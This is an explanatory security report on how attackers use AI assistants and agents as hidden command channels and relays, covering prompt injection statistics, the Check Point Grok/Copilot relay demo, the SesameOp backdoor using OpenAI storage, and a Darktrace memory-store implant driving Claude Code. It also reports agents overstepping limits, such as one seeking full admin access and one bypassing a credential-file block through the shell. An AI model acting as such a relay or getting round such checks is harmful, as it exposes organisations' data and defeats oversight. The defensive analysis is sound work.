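# How Attackers Use AI Agents to Hide or Relay Malicious Traffic, and How to Defend Against It

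## Command channels, relays and what AI agents add

A command channel (command and control, or C2) is the path by which an attacker sends orders to compromised computers and gets results back. Breaking into a machine rarely achieves much by itself, because the intruder often lands on one employee's laptop or one exposed server with little idea of what else is on the network or where the valuable files are. Looking around, moving to other machines and carrying data out can take weeks or months, and the attacker needs to communicate with the compromised machines throughout. In *Command & Control*, a review from the University of Birmingham, Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014) call the channel an essential step of current attacks and therefore a good place to stop them. If defenders cut the channel before any data leaves, they prevent the theft even though the attacker got in.

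Since 2025, researchers and investigators have described AI assistants and agents at several points along this path, both as attackers' tools and as victims. Knowing how ordinary command channels work and how defenders find them helps show what is new in these cases.

### Implants, beaconing and the ways to cut a channel

An implant is a malicious program that runs on a compromised machine, at the victim's end of the channel, and carries out commands sent from outside. It usually opens the connection itself, because firewalls tend to block unsolicited inbound connections but allow ordinary web traffic out. Defenders call outbound traffic "egress" and the implant's regular check-ins for new commands "beaconing".

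Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, set out the exchange for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised break-in tests that real attackers also use. At intervals, which the operator can randomise, the implant contacts the attacker's server and identifies itself. The server replies with orders, or with a stock answer if there are none. The implant carries out the orders and sends the output back in a separate request, which the server may acknowledge. An operator can shape these messages to resemble the traffic of a popular website, and encryption hides their content. Their size, direction and timing stay visible, though. Using only such metadata, Parssegny and colleagues trained classifiers that reached mean F1 scores between 0.78 and 1 on traffic with four known disguises. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious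 traffic caught; 1 is perfect.)

Defenders mostly block channels by destination, comparing the network addresses and domain names their machines contact with lists of known bad ones. Attackers respond by changing the destination. Gardiner and colleagues describe the crudest method, which is to use a server or domain briefly and abandon it once it appears on a blocklist. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, lists more elaborate methods, such as rotating many addresses behind one domain, or having the implant and the attacker compute the same long series of domain names so that nobody can block them all in advance.

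Tracing is even harder when the attacker uses a relay, a system that passes traffic between two others so that they don't appear to be in contact. According to MITRE, a defender can typically identify the last relay before the traffic enters the network, but may not be able to identify any of the earlier ones. A residential proxy is a relay on a home or office connection that makes an attacker's traffic look like an ordinary user's.

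Attackers can also run their servers in a large cloud provider's address range, which many organisations cannot block without cutting off services they depend on. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) examines one such server in Microsoft's cloud. Stricter networks use an allowlist, which names the only destinations or actions they permit, but the big cloud and office services are usually on that list too.

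### Hiding in trusted services

Attackers can also give up the private server and pass messages through someone else's. An implant can read its commands from a draft email, a shared file or a calendar entry, and leave its results in the same place. Network logs then show a connection to Google or Microsoft, which hundreds of other machines in the building make every day, and the provider's encryption protects the content.

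The practice is old and common. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020, last revised May 2026) lists more than fifty groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used web services for two-way communication. One program communicated through Gmail's web interface. Another left messages as unsent drafts in a shared Outlook account. Others used Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive or Google Calendar events.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (February 2026) described an espionage campaign by a group with suspected links to China. The campaign had 53 confirmed victims, mostly telecommunications companies and governments, in 42 countries. Its implant used a Google Sheets spreadsheet as the command channel. The operator wrote an order into the sheet, and the implant polled the sheet, carried out the order and wrote back the result. It polled often while the operator was active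 and much less often when no orders arrived, which reduced traffic. Google Sheets was working as designed, so Google had no flaw to fix. The investigation began with an alert about a suspicious process on one victim's server.

The attacker's weakness in this arrangement is that it needs an account, which the provider can close. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) names Gmail, Dropbox and Notion as familiar channels of this kind and notes that a provider can easily shut one down by blocking the account or revoking the key that a program uses to log in. Google disabled the spreadsheet group's accounts, terminated the attacker's cloud projects and, with its partners, took down the related infrastructure. In *Google Strengthens Global Cybersecurity After Dismantling a Vast Digital Espionage Network*, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) judged the operation largely neutralised,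 although Google Threat Intelligence Group expects the attackers to work hard to rebuild.

Closing an attacker's account only helps if it happens in time, and it often happens late. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Yao, Fuller and colleagues, analysed 10,000 malware samples and found 893 that abused a total of 29 web applications. This is not a rate for malware in general, because 7,000 of the samples came from a collection of files already under suspicion. On average, 253 days passed between the attacker creating the material on the web service and the malware first appearing on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning. During that time, the provider had little to act on. By the time they wrote the paper, Yao and colleagues had worked with providers to remove half of the material that was still active; Georgia Tech (2023) later put the share at 79.8%. Relying on an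 account is therefore a real weakness for attackers, but many have still had months to work. A channel that needs no account would remove that weakness.

### What a tool-using agent does

A tool-using agent is an AI model run in a loop that can act through tools such as a browser, email or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program combines the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The program makes any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

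In Codex and many similar agents, the program runs on the user's machine while the model runs on a provider's servers. As in the Cobalt Strike exchange, a program inside the network reports to an outside server, receives text that determines its next action, acts, and reports again. The purpose is entirely different, but connection records alone don't show it. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) makes a similar point about agents' calls to remote tools, which can number in the dozens for one task and can resemble beaconing in structure and timing. Defenders have long treated a machine-like rhythm as a warning sign, but an office full of agents produces that rhythm all day for legitimate reasons.

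Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a CV containing hidden instructions for the screening system to approve the applicant.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to external tools and data. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that hundreds of companies have adopted it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

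A skill is an installable package of instructions, and sometimes code, that extends what an agent can do. The agent may follow the instructions and run the code with its own permissions, so installing a skill means trusting whoever wrote it.

An API router is a service that forwards requests and responses between an agent and AI model providers. Routers are possible because, as Bolin explains, agents such as Codex let the user choose the address they send model requests to.

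Prompt injection is the hardest of these to eliminate. The user's request, a web page and the output of a tool all reach the model as text in one prompt. Developers can label some of this text as data and train the model to give it less weight. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes such measures as overlays on a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted helper that an outsider can persuade to misuse its authority.

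### Four positions for AI in an attack

Malware can use an AI service as a relay. An implant already on the victim's machine contacts a well-known AI assistant instead of the attacker's server. The assistant fetches a web page that the attacker controls and returns its content, so anyone monitoring the victim's network sees only traffic to and from the assistant. Attackers already use other trusted services this way, but an AI relay may not require an account. Check Point Research built one in a laboratory demonstration with Grok and Microsoft Copilot, without logging in to either.

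AI can also direct the malware, with a model or an agent making some of the decisions that a human operator or fixed code would otherwise make. MITRE records one case seen in use, a program called LAMEHUG, which queried a model through the AI platform Hugging Face for Windows commands and ran them on compromised machines. It then sent the stolen files to ordinary attacker-controlled servers, so defenders could still look for that outgoing traffic.

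The attacker may instead use an agent that the victim organisation installed, making it follow outside orders through prompt injection. The agent then does the implant's job, with no conventional malware needed at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. It also compares a compromised agent to an insider, who can steal data with legitimate access while appearing to work normally. Researchers use "promptware" to mean injected instructions that behave like malware, with stages such as persistence and remote control.

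The last position is around the agent, where the attacker supplies a component the agent depends on. A malicious API router sits between the agent and its model and can read or alter traffic in either direction. A malicious skill, tool or installer sits on the agent's machine, where it can leak data or set up a relay. Sohail describes a related scenario in which an attacker lists a malicious MCP server in a public registry and an agent sends it confidential material during a normal call. Here the user has approved the destination, so a blocklist of known bad addresses is unlikely to help much.

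One attack can combine these positions. For example, a poisoned skill might install an implant that uses an AI assistant as its relay. The distinction still matters because the positions require different defenses. An AI provider can restrict what its assistant fetches for anonymous visitors, but it can do little about a router that a developer chose to use.

### Three grades of evidence

Published cases vary widely in how much they prove. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build the attack and test it on systems they control or against a live service. This shows that the attack worked under those conditions on that date, but it doesn't show whether any criminal has tried it. The provider may also have fixed the vulnerability since then.

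A code sample with no confirmed victims is a program found outside the laboratory, often in a public malware collection. It shows that someone wrote the program, but that person may have been a criminal, a student or another researcher, and the program may never have worked outside a test.

If an attack is graded as seen in use, investigators have found traces of it on victims' systems or in a provider's records. That grade applies to individual claims about the attack, not to the whole account. For instance, Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed the spreadsheet channel and the 53 victims, but did not directly observe the attackers taking sensitive data in that campaign. It inferred their likely aim from the machines they chose and from earlier intrusions of the same type. Victim counts need similar care. Yao and colleagues estimated that the malware in their study could have infected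 up to 909,788 victims, using public figures such as page views on 33 pieces of abused content. That estimate is best read as a ceiling, since one victim may account for many views and some visitors may not have been victims.

Much of the research in this field comes from companies that sell detection products. Check Point sells network security. Google promotes its own monitoring service in its account of the espionage campaign, and Yao and colleagues worked with Netskope, a cloud security vendor that supplied most of their samples. Vendor research is still useful because vendors see inside far more networks than universities do, and Google could examine the abused accounts directly because it ran the service. But a vendor benefits when a threat looks new and widespread, and has little incentive to report the months when it found nothing. Descriptions of how an attack works are usually the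 easiest part to check, because other researchers can repeat a test or examine the same file. Claims about how common an attack is, or how well a product catches it, deserve more suspicion until people with no product to sell have checked them.

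## The conditions that make agents useful to attackers

Most of the features that help attackers are ones users want. An agent that couldn't read outside documents, reach the web or act without asking for approval would do little useful work. Different attacks also rely on different features, so a setting that protects against a hijacked agent may do nothing to stop attackers from using an AI service as a relay.

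### Instructions and data arrive together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that models are useful because they follow written instructions, and that prompt injection works because they do so wherever the instructions come from. Developers therefore can't simply train models to stop following instructions.

An agent also can't ignore everything that comes from outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that this outside text is supposed to change what the agent does. The paper compares prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and runs more code.

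The National Cyber Security Centre's term "confusable deputy" adapts an older one, "confused deputy", which describes ordinary software that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a company's reporting program is allowed to write to the billing records, and any employee can tell it where to save a report. An employee with no access to the billing records can name them as the destination, and the program will overwrite them. The employee doesn't need to steal a password because the program already has permission to write there.

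An email agent is in a similar position. It can read its owner's inbox and send mail from the owner's account. A stranger has permission to do neither, but can send the agent a message asking it to forward something. If the agent complies, ordinary access controls will allow it, because the agent is permitted to send mail. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places confused deputy attacks among the threats that appear once an agent can use tools.

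Attackers usually rely on this weakness to hijack an agent, and malicious skills and tools can exploit it too. Malware that uses an AI service as a relay, or requests commands from a model, doesn't need it, because the malware acts as the user and the model is following its request.

### How often prompt injection works

Success rates vary widely with the model, the task and the attacker's persistence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, favoring those that worked across several models. It used them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attack counted as successful if it caused serious harm, such as leaking private data or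 destroying files.

An attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another laboratory, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

Those attacks were fixed in advance and couldn't adjust as a determined attacker would. For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker's newest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic's detectors, which scan tool results for injected instructions, cut the success rate to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

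Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as an everyday risk. But an attacker who wants a lasting foothold may need to succeed only once.

In that harder test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic's safeguards send requests that resemble dangerous security work to Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the product people use includes this handoff, so the success rate across all requests is the better guide to its security.

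Earlier results show how much a model's score depends on the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in most coding attempts against several newer Claude models. Resistance seems to have improved on tasks that involve operating a screen. An attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, while Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14 scenarios with a similar number of attempts allowed. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

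*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, is less reassuring about the best models. It adapts attacks from PromptArmor's own threat research to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The average for the first 21 models tested was 34.9%, and Grok 4.5 was worst at 91.4%. The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and Astra overlap, so the test doesn't establish which of the two is safer. Google's models did best on this test and Anthropic's did best on Gray Swan's, but the two tests covered different model versions.

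Products with several layers of protection can do much better. Anthropic's browser test made ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded; with the full set, none did. The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

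### A route to the outside

An assistant used as a relay must be able to fetch a page that the attacker controls. A hijacked agent needs a way to receive new instructions from outside and a way to reply, but it can do both with much less than a web browser. Willison notes that an agent can leak data just by loading an image or offering the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen information.

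Developers try to narrow these routes, and researchers keep finding gaps. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects many examples, including these three laboratory demonstrations:

- Salesforce's agent could display images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one trusted domain had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there.
- Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and also links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following them.
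- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Images in such an email could leak data when the user opened it.

Paul's demonstration extracted only a few words, but a command channel doesn't need much capacity, because a command can be as short as a file name.

### Traffic that looks normal

An organisation whose staff use a hosted AI assistant has to let their machines connect to the provider. This helps both malware that uses an assistant as a relay and malware that gets its next instructions from a hosted model.

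Attackers can get data past an allowlist by sending it to a trusted provider's domain. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, limited outbound web traffic to a list of approved domains, which included the one that programs use to reach Anthropic's models. In January 2026, Willison described a laboratory demonstration by PromptArmor in which a hijacked agent uploaded the user's files to that domain, into an account controlled by the attacker. The destination alone would not have looked suspicious, because Cowork is an Anthropic product and the domain belongs to Anthropic.

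The demonstration shows why such traffic gets through, but it doesn't measure how many organisations allow or inspect it. A company that decrypts and examines its outbound traffic could have spotted the upload, but only by checking whose account received the files, since the destination was legitimate.

PromptArmor's method also required an account, which Anthropic could close. Check Point's relay required none, so the provider was left with less precise measures, such as limiting requests by network address. Anonymous access makes relaying easier, but attackers don't need it, since they have long run channels through services that require accounts.

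### Memory and scheduled tasks

Many agents retain memory between sessions, which makes them more useful as implants because the attacker doesn't have to hijack them again each time. Zhang and colleagues explain that long-term memory lets an agent accumulate experience and track its user's preferences, but also allows slow poisoning. An attacker can plant material that does nothing at first and takes effect in a later task, after passing any filter that examines one exchange at a time. A file that the agent reads at the start of every session could serve the same purpose.

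Scheduled tasks let attackers reach an agent at regular intervals. An agent that checks an inbox every hour will read an attacker's new message within the hour, much as a beaconing implant regularly checks for commands. Because the user set the schedule for ordinary reasons, the timing and destination of the traffic may not look suspicious.

Memory is also worth stealing. The personal details in Paul's demonstration came from what Claude had remembered about the user.

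### Users who don't check

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

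A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being watched but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Even so, the drop in refusals suggests that repeated requests wear down people's attention.

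Anthropic published these figures to support auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks actions it flags as dangerous. The classifier stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so by design a person now sees fewer of the agent's actions.

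How well this works against hijacking is in dispute. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against the comparable mode in OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded, although OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the results. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a laboratory attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that the attack worked about 80% of the time.

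The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older Claude model, while Rehberger targeted auto mode itself. Rehberger's test is closer to what an organisation would face from an intruder who singles it out.

User approval matters mainly when an attacker has hijacked an agent or supplied one of its components. It does not stop malware from relaying traffic through a public assistant, because the malware is the only user in that conversation.

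### Exposed agents and broad permissions

Some people run agents on their own machines or servers and control them remotely. If the control interface is open to the internet and has no proper login, an outsider can give the agent orders. The outsider doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent accepts those orders as if they came from its owner.

The number of agents that attackers could use is potentially large. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to its user's messaging system, had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old, according to Willison. Stars are a rough measure of interest and don't show how many people have installed the software or how many of those installations strangers can reach.

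An agent's permissions determine how much an intruder gains. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists credentials with excessive privileges and unvetted servers among the main risks of MCP. It cites a 2025 report that a malicious update made an MCP server secretly copy every email it handled to an attacker. An agent connected to that server would have exposed its owner's mail without anyone hijacking the model.

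Agents can also end up with more access than their owners intended. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. In a laboratory demonstration against Google's Antigravity coding tool, PromptArmor found that the agent's file-reading tools blocked access to a protected credentials file, but the agent bypassed this restriction by reading the file through the shell.

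Even careful owners find it difficult to set the right limits on an agent. *Systems Security Foundations* notes that web agents often act through individual clicks and keystrokes. A company may want to forbid an agent from sending out its customer list, but that rule is hard to express as limits on clicks and keystrokes.

### The lethal trifecta and its limits

Willison calls the combination of three agent capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent gather the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft, and Willison considers external communication the easiest to restrict.

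The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a detector's success rate. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failure in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The results from Gray Swan's adaptive attacker support his argument.

But the trifecta describes data theft by a hijacked agent, which differs from relaying traffic. In Check Point's demonstration, the implant was already on the victim's machine and could collect data itself, so the assistant didn't need access to anyone's files. The assistant handled content from an attacker's page, but it didn't have to mistake any of it for an instruction, because its user had asked it to fetch the page and return the contents. Of the three capabilities, only external communication was essential. An assistant with no access to private data could therefore pass Willison's test and still make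 a good relay. It would still be a kind of confused deputy, because the attacker exploits the trust that the victim's network places in it.

The trifecta also doesn't cover some attacks through malicious components, such as an API router that reads the traffic passing through it without deceiving the model. A hijacked agent can delete files or attack other machines without needing private data.

The table separates the conditions that each position requires from those that only make the attack easier.

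| Condition | AI service as relay | AI-directed malware | Hijacked agent | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mixes instructions and data | Not needed | Not needed | Necessary, unless the attacker can give orders directly | Helps |
| Assistant or agent can reach the outside | Necessary | Not needed | Necessary for remote control | Helps |
| Network allows traffic to the AI provider | Necessary | Necessary if the model is hosted | Helps | Helps |
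| Service works without an account | Helps | Helps | Not needed | Not needed |
| Memory, files or scheduled tasks persist | Not needed | Not needed | Helps | Helps |
| Agent acts without human approval | Not needed | Not needed | Helps | Helps |
| Agent is exposed or has broad permissions | Not needed | Not needed | Helps | Helps |

AI-directed malware requires the least from the AI system. The malware can carry out commands and send data itself, so the model only has to return text. If the model ran on the compromised machine, the malware wouldn't need to connect to a provider.

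External communication matters for both relays and hijacked agents, but different people control it in each case. An organisation can restrict where its own agents connect, but not where a public assistant on someone else's servers connects. Its only direct way to stop such an assistant from relaying its traffic is to control which of its machines and programs may contact the assistant.

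## AI services as a relay between malware and its operator

Malware can exchange messages with its operator through an AI company's servers in at least three ways. It can prompt a public assistant to visit the attacker's website, which Check Point Research demonstrated in a laboratory in February 2026. It can leave messages in the storage an AI company provides for developers, as attackers did in a real intrusion that Microsoft investigated in 2025. It can also use the memory that some AI agents share between sessions. Darktrace, which sells network monitoring products, describes a laboratory demonstration of this third method in *Living off the AI* (November 2026).

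In every case, the attacker has already infected a machine by some other means. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a key prerequisite of Check Point's method, and it applies equally to the other two. The AI service only gives the attacker a less conspicuous way to communicate with the malware, so ordinary measures to prevent or detect infections help against all three.

### Assistants that fetch web pages

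Check Point looked for AI assistants that worked without an account or API key and could open a website the researchers chose, send data to it and return data from it. Grok and Microsoft Copilot met these requirements.

In one published test, a program on the infected machine collected basic details about the computer. It then opened the assistant's public web page in a hidden window and asked the assistant to visit a site the researchers had built, including the computer's details in the request. The assistant's servers contacted the site, which returned a page about Siamese cats with a command planted in it. The assistant repeated the command in its answer, and the program extracted and ran it. The command opened the Windows calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something worse.

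The assistant's servers connect to the attacker's site, so a blocklist on the victim's network has no connection to that site to match. Only the AI company (Microsoft, or xAI for Grok) can see both the victim's connection to the assistant and the assistant's connection to the attacker's site.

Both services refused to visit certain kinds of address, and Check Point found that some services tried to block or clean up requests that obviously carried sensitive or malicious material. These checks did not stop the exchange. Such traffic is hard to detect with a content filter because the assistant is meant to visit pages and report what is on them, and neither the request nor the page has to contain anything recognisably harmful.

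In this method, the assistant's model only relays messages, by reading the page and writing the reply. The channel may be less reliable than a stored file because the model writes each answer anew and could paraphrase a command or leave it out. Check Point published no figures on how often this happened.

Check Point also kept its test program simple. A real implant would check in repeatedly, wait when told to and download more software, and Check Point argues that none of this would be hard to add. That is probably true of the programming, but the channel might not survive weeks of use, because AI companies limit heavy use and try to detect automated visitors. Check Point used an embedded browser because it expected cruder automated requests to run into such limits. Its test showed a few successful exchanges, but it didn't report how long the channel lasted or how much data it could carry.

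### What Microsoft and xAI did

Check Point reported its findings to the security teams at both companies. *Asystenci AI jako ukryte kanały dla malware* (Gontarek, 2026) reports that by 26 February, Microsoft had already changed its product and nobody had yet observed the method in a real attack.

Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages, but it doesn't specify the change. The post is on an anonymous site, so it is a weak source. It also quotes Microsoft advising customers to use several layers of defense because attackers may try to communicate through many kinds of service. The post says xAI had not commented publicly on any change to Grok as of 20 February.

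An outsider can't tell from this whether Microsoft closed the route or only made it less convenient. Until someone repeats the test and publishes the result, a cautious defender would assume that a public assistant with web access can still act as a relay.

Check Point considers the problem abuse of a service rather than a conventional software bug. It wants AI companies to require a login, tighten how their assistants fetch pages, and give business customers more visibility and control over the sites that models visit. Requiring a login would do the most to restore the usual remedy of closing the attacker's account, but it would also turn away casual visitors, whom these companies presumably want.

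Even if its service doesn't require a login, an AI company can refuse to fetch an attacker's site once the company knows about it, although the attacker can then register another. Limiting requests by network address is less precise, because people in the same office often share one public address and a strict limit could block them all.

### OpenAI's storage as a drop point

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had kept access for several months. The team found a previously unknown backdoor, an implant that gives an intruder lasting hidden access, and named it SesameOp. Microsoft published its findings on 3 November 2025. This case is graded "seen in use" because the evidence is first-hand, from the victim's systems.

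The SesameOp malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom AI agents and store their instructions and conversations. SesameOp used only the storage. It carried a key to an OpenAI account and checked that account for entries its operator had left. Each entry had a label indicating whether the malware should wait or collect an order.

When there was an order, the malware downloaded it as an encrypted message, deleted the message from the account, then decrypted the order and ran it on the victim's machine. It encrypted the output, posted it to the account as a new message and added an entry with a different label to signal to the operator that a result was ready. The operator and the malware never connected to each other. This setup closely resembles the Google Sheets campaign, with an OpenAI account in place of the spreadsheet.

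No AI model chose SesameOp's targets, wrote its commands or read its orders, so reports that call it "AI malware" are misleading. One of its components had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but Microsoft found that it used neither OpenAI's tools for building agents nor the features that run a model. A joint review by Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the account the malware used had made only a limited number of API calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services. Training models to refuse harmful requests could not have helped, because the malware never made a request to a model.

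OpenAI couldn't have read the encrypted orders, but it could in principle have noticed that the account repeatedly stored and deleted encrypted messages without ever running a model, which is a strange way to use an AI service. It would have had to look for this pattern among a very large number of developers, some of whom do odd things for innocent reasons.

The attackers had also planted web shells, small programs on a web server that run an intruder's commands, inside the victim's network. Other malicious processes passed commands to these shells. A machine could therefore have received commands sent through OpenAI without contacting OpenAI itself, so a search for machines with suspicious AI traffic would have found only part of the intrusion.

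The investigators had found that the attackers were loading malicious code into some of Microsoft's Visual Studio utilities. They then searched for other utilities that were loading unusual code, which led them to SesameOp. The Google Sheets investigation also began with something suspicious on a machine rather than in the traffic. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a well-disguised channel is easier to find by examining the infected machine than by examining its traffic.

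Microsoft judged that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage. It didn't name the victim or the group responsible, or report how much of the months-long intrusion relied on SesameOp. The case is good evidence that one capable attacker chose this method, but we can't tell from it how many others have.

OpenAI disabled the key and the account that it believed the attackers had used. Because the malware contained its key, any copy with that key would have lost contact at once. The web shells therefore mattered as much as the channel, because the attackers would have needed another way into the network to install a copy with a new key.

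OpenAI also planned to withdraw the Assistants API in August 2026, a decision Microsoft doesn't link to the attack. If OpenAI kept to that date, no copy of SesameOp can now receive commands through the API, whichever key it uses. But an attacker could build the same kind of relay on another service, because Microsoft found no vulnerability or misconfiguration in the API, and any service that stores text for its customers can store commands.

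### Shared agent memory

Darktrace's demonstration used a newer kind of storage called a memory store, which is a collection of text files in a customer's workspace on Anthropic's Claude platform. It lets agents on a service called Claude Managed Agents remember things between sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share and use at the same time. Sharing is convenient for a team of agents, but it also makes a store useful for passing messages between two places.

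*Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a relay. The researchers took control of a Linux machine where a developer used Claude Code and collected the Claude credentials that the developer's tools had left there. They then created a memory store with three files, for check-ins, orders and results. On the infected machine, a small program kept starting new Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off. Each session recorded a check-in, read the next order, carried it out and recorded the result. The operator read the results remotely and wrote another order.

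The orders were in plain English, so the operator could state an aim and leave Claude to work out the commands. Claude did far more than Grok or Copilot did for Check Point, because it acted as the implant as well as using the relay.

The agent completed a theft on a simulated company network with nine orders. It mapped the network, found employees' names and a password on an open file server, and worked out whose account the password belonged to. It then used that account to download a 1 GB file from a shared folder, and uploaded the file in three pieces to Anthropic's file storage. The simulation shows that the channel can support an intrusion from start to finish, but not how well the attack would work at a real company where people are monitoring the network.

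In Darktrace's test, every order and result after the initial set-up passed through the same Anthropic address that Claude Code contacts for its model. This hid the traffic better than SesameOp did. Microsoft suggests that defenders list which programs on their machines contact OpenAI's API, and SesameOp, which hid inside another program, might well have stood out on such a list. In Darktrace's test, Anthropic's own program contacted Anthropic, from the machine of a developer who already used it and with that developer's key.

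To use the technique, an attacker must already control a developer's machine and find the right kind of credentials on it. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Zorz that a standard API key can reach memory stores but OAuth credentials can't. OAuth is a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A developer who signs in that way would not leave credentials on the machine that could open this channel. The technique didn't depend on a vulnerability in the Claude platform, and Darktrace has not seen it in real attacks.

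The stolen API key gave the operator a channel, but the agent could reach the company's network only because the attacker could already run programs on a machine inside it. Someone with only the key could have run up a bill or read the workspace's files, but could not have used Claude Code to search the company's shared folders. Application Security Standards' *Protect AI API Keys Like Production Credentials to Prevent Breach* therefore overstates the key's role in this case with its heading that a stolen key "was enough".

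*Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used a stolen key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks, spending an average of nearly $29,000 worth of credits a day. The article doesn't describe a command channel, but the case shows that a stolen key can keep working for weeks even while the bill climbs. An operator who sends nine short orders would add much less to the bill.

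Anthropic lets customers limit what each agent may do with a memory store and return a store to an earlier version. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from. The orders in Darktrace's test were in readable English, so a customer who opened the log would probably have understood at once what was happening.

The researchers found that a key holder can add a memory store to a workspace even if the organisation has never used Managed Agents. Such an organisation has no reason to check its memory stores and may not know that it can have any. Keeping the feature off until an administrator requests it would help more than a detailed log, which someone would have to open.

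Darktrace tested only Claude. Bazalgette told Zorz that memory stores are specific to that platform, although OpenAI has an equivalent of the file-upload service that carried the stolen data. He thinks exposure depends mainly on whether a provider offers text storage through the same interface as its models. He described this as a trade-off between capability and exposure, and didn't call it a flaw. He has a commercial reason to want companies to worry about traffic their existing tools let through, but his point about storage is easy to check, and SesameOp supports it.

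### Who can cut the channel

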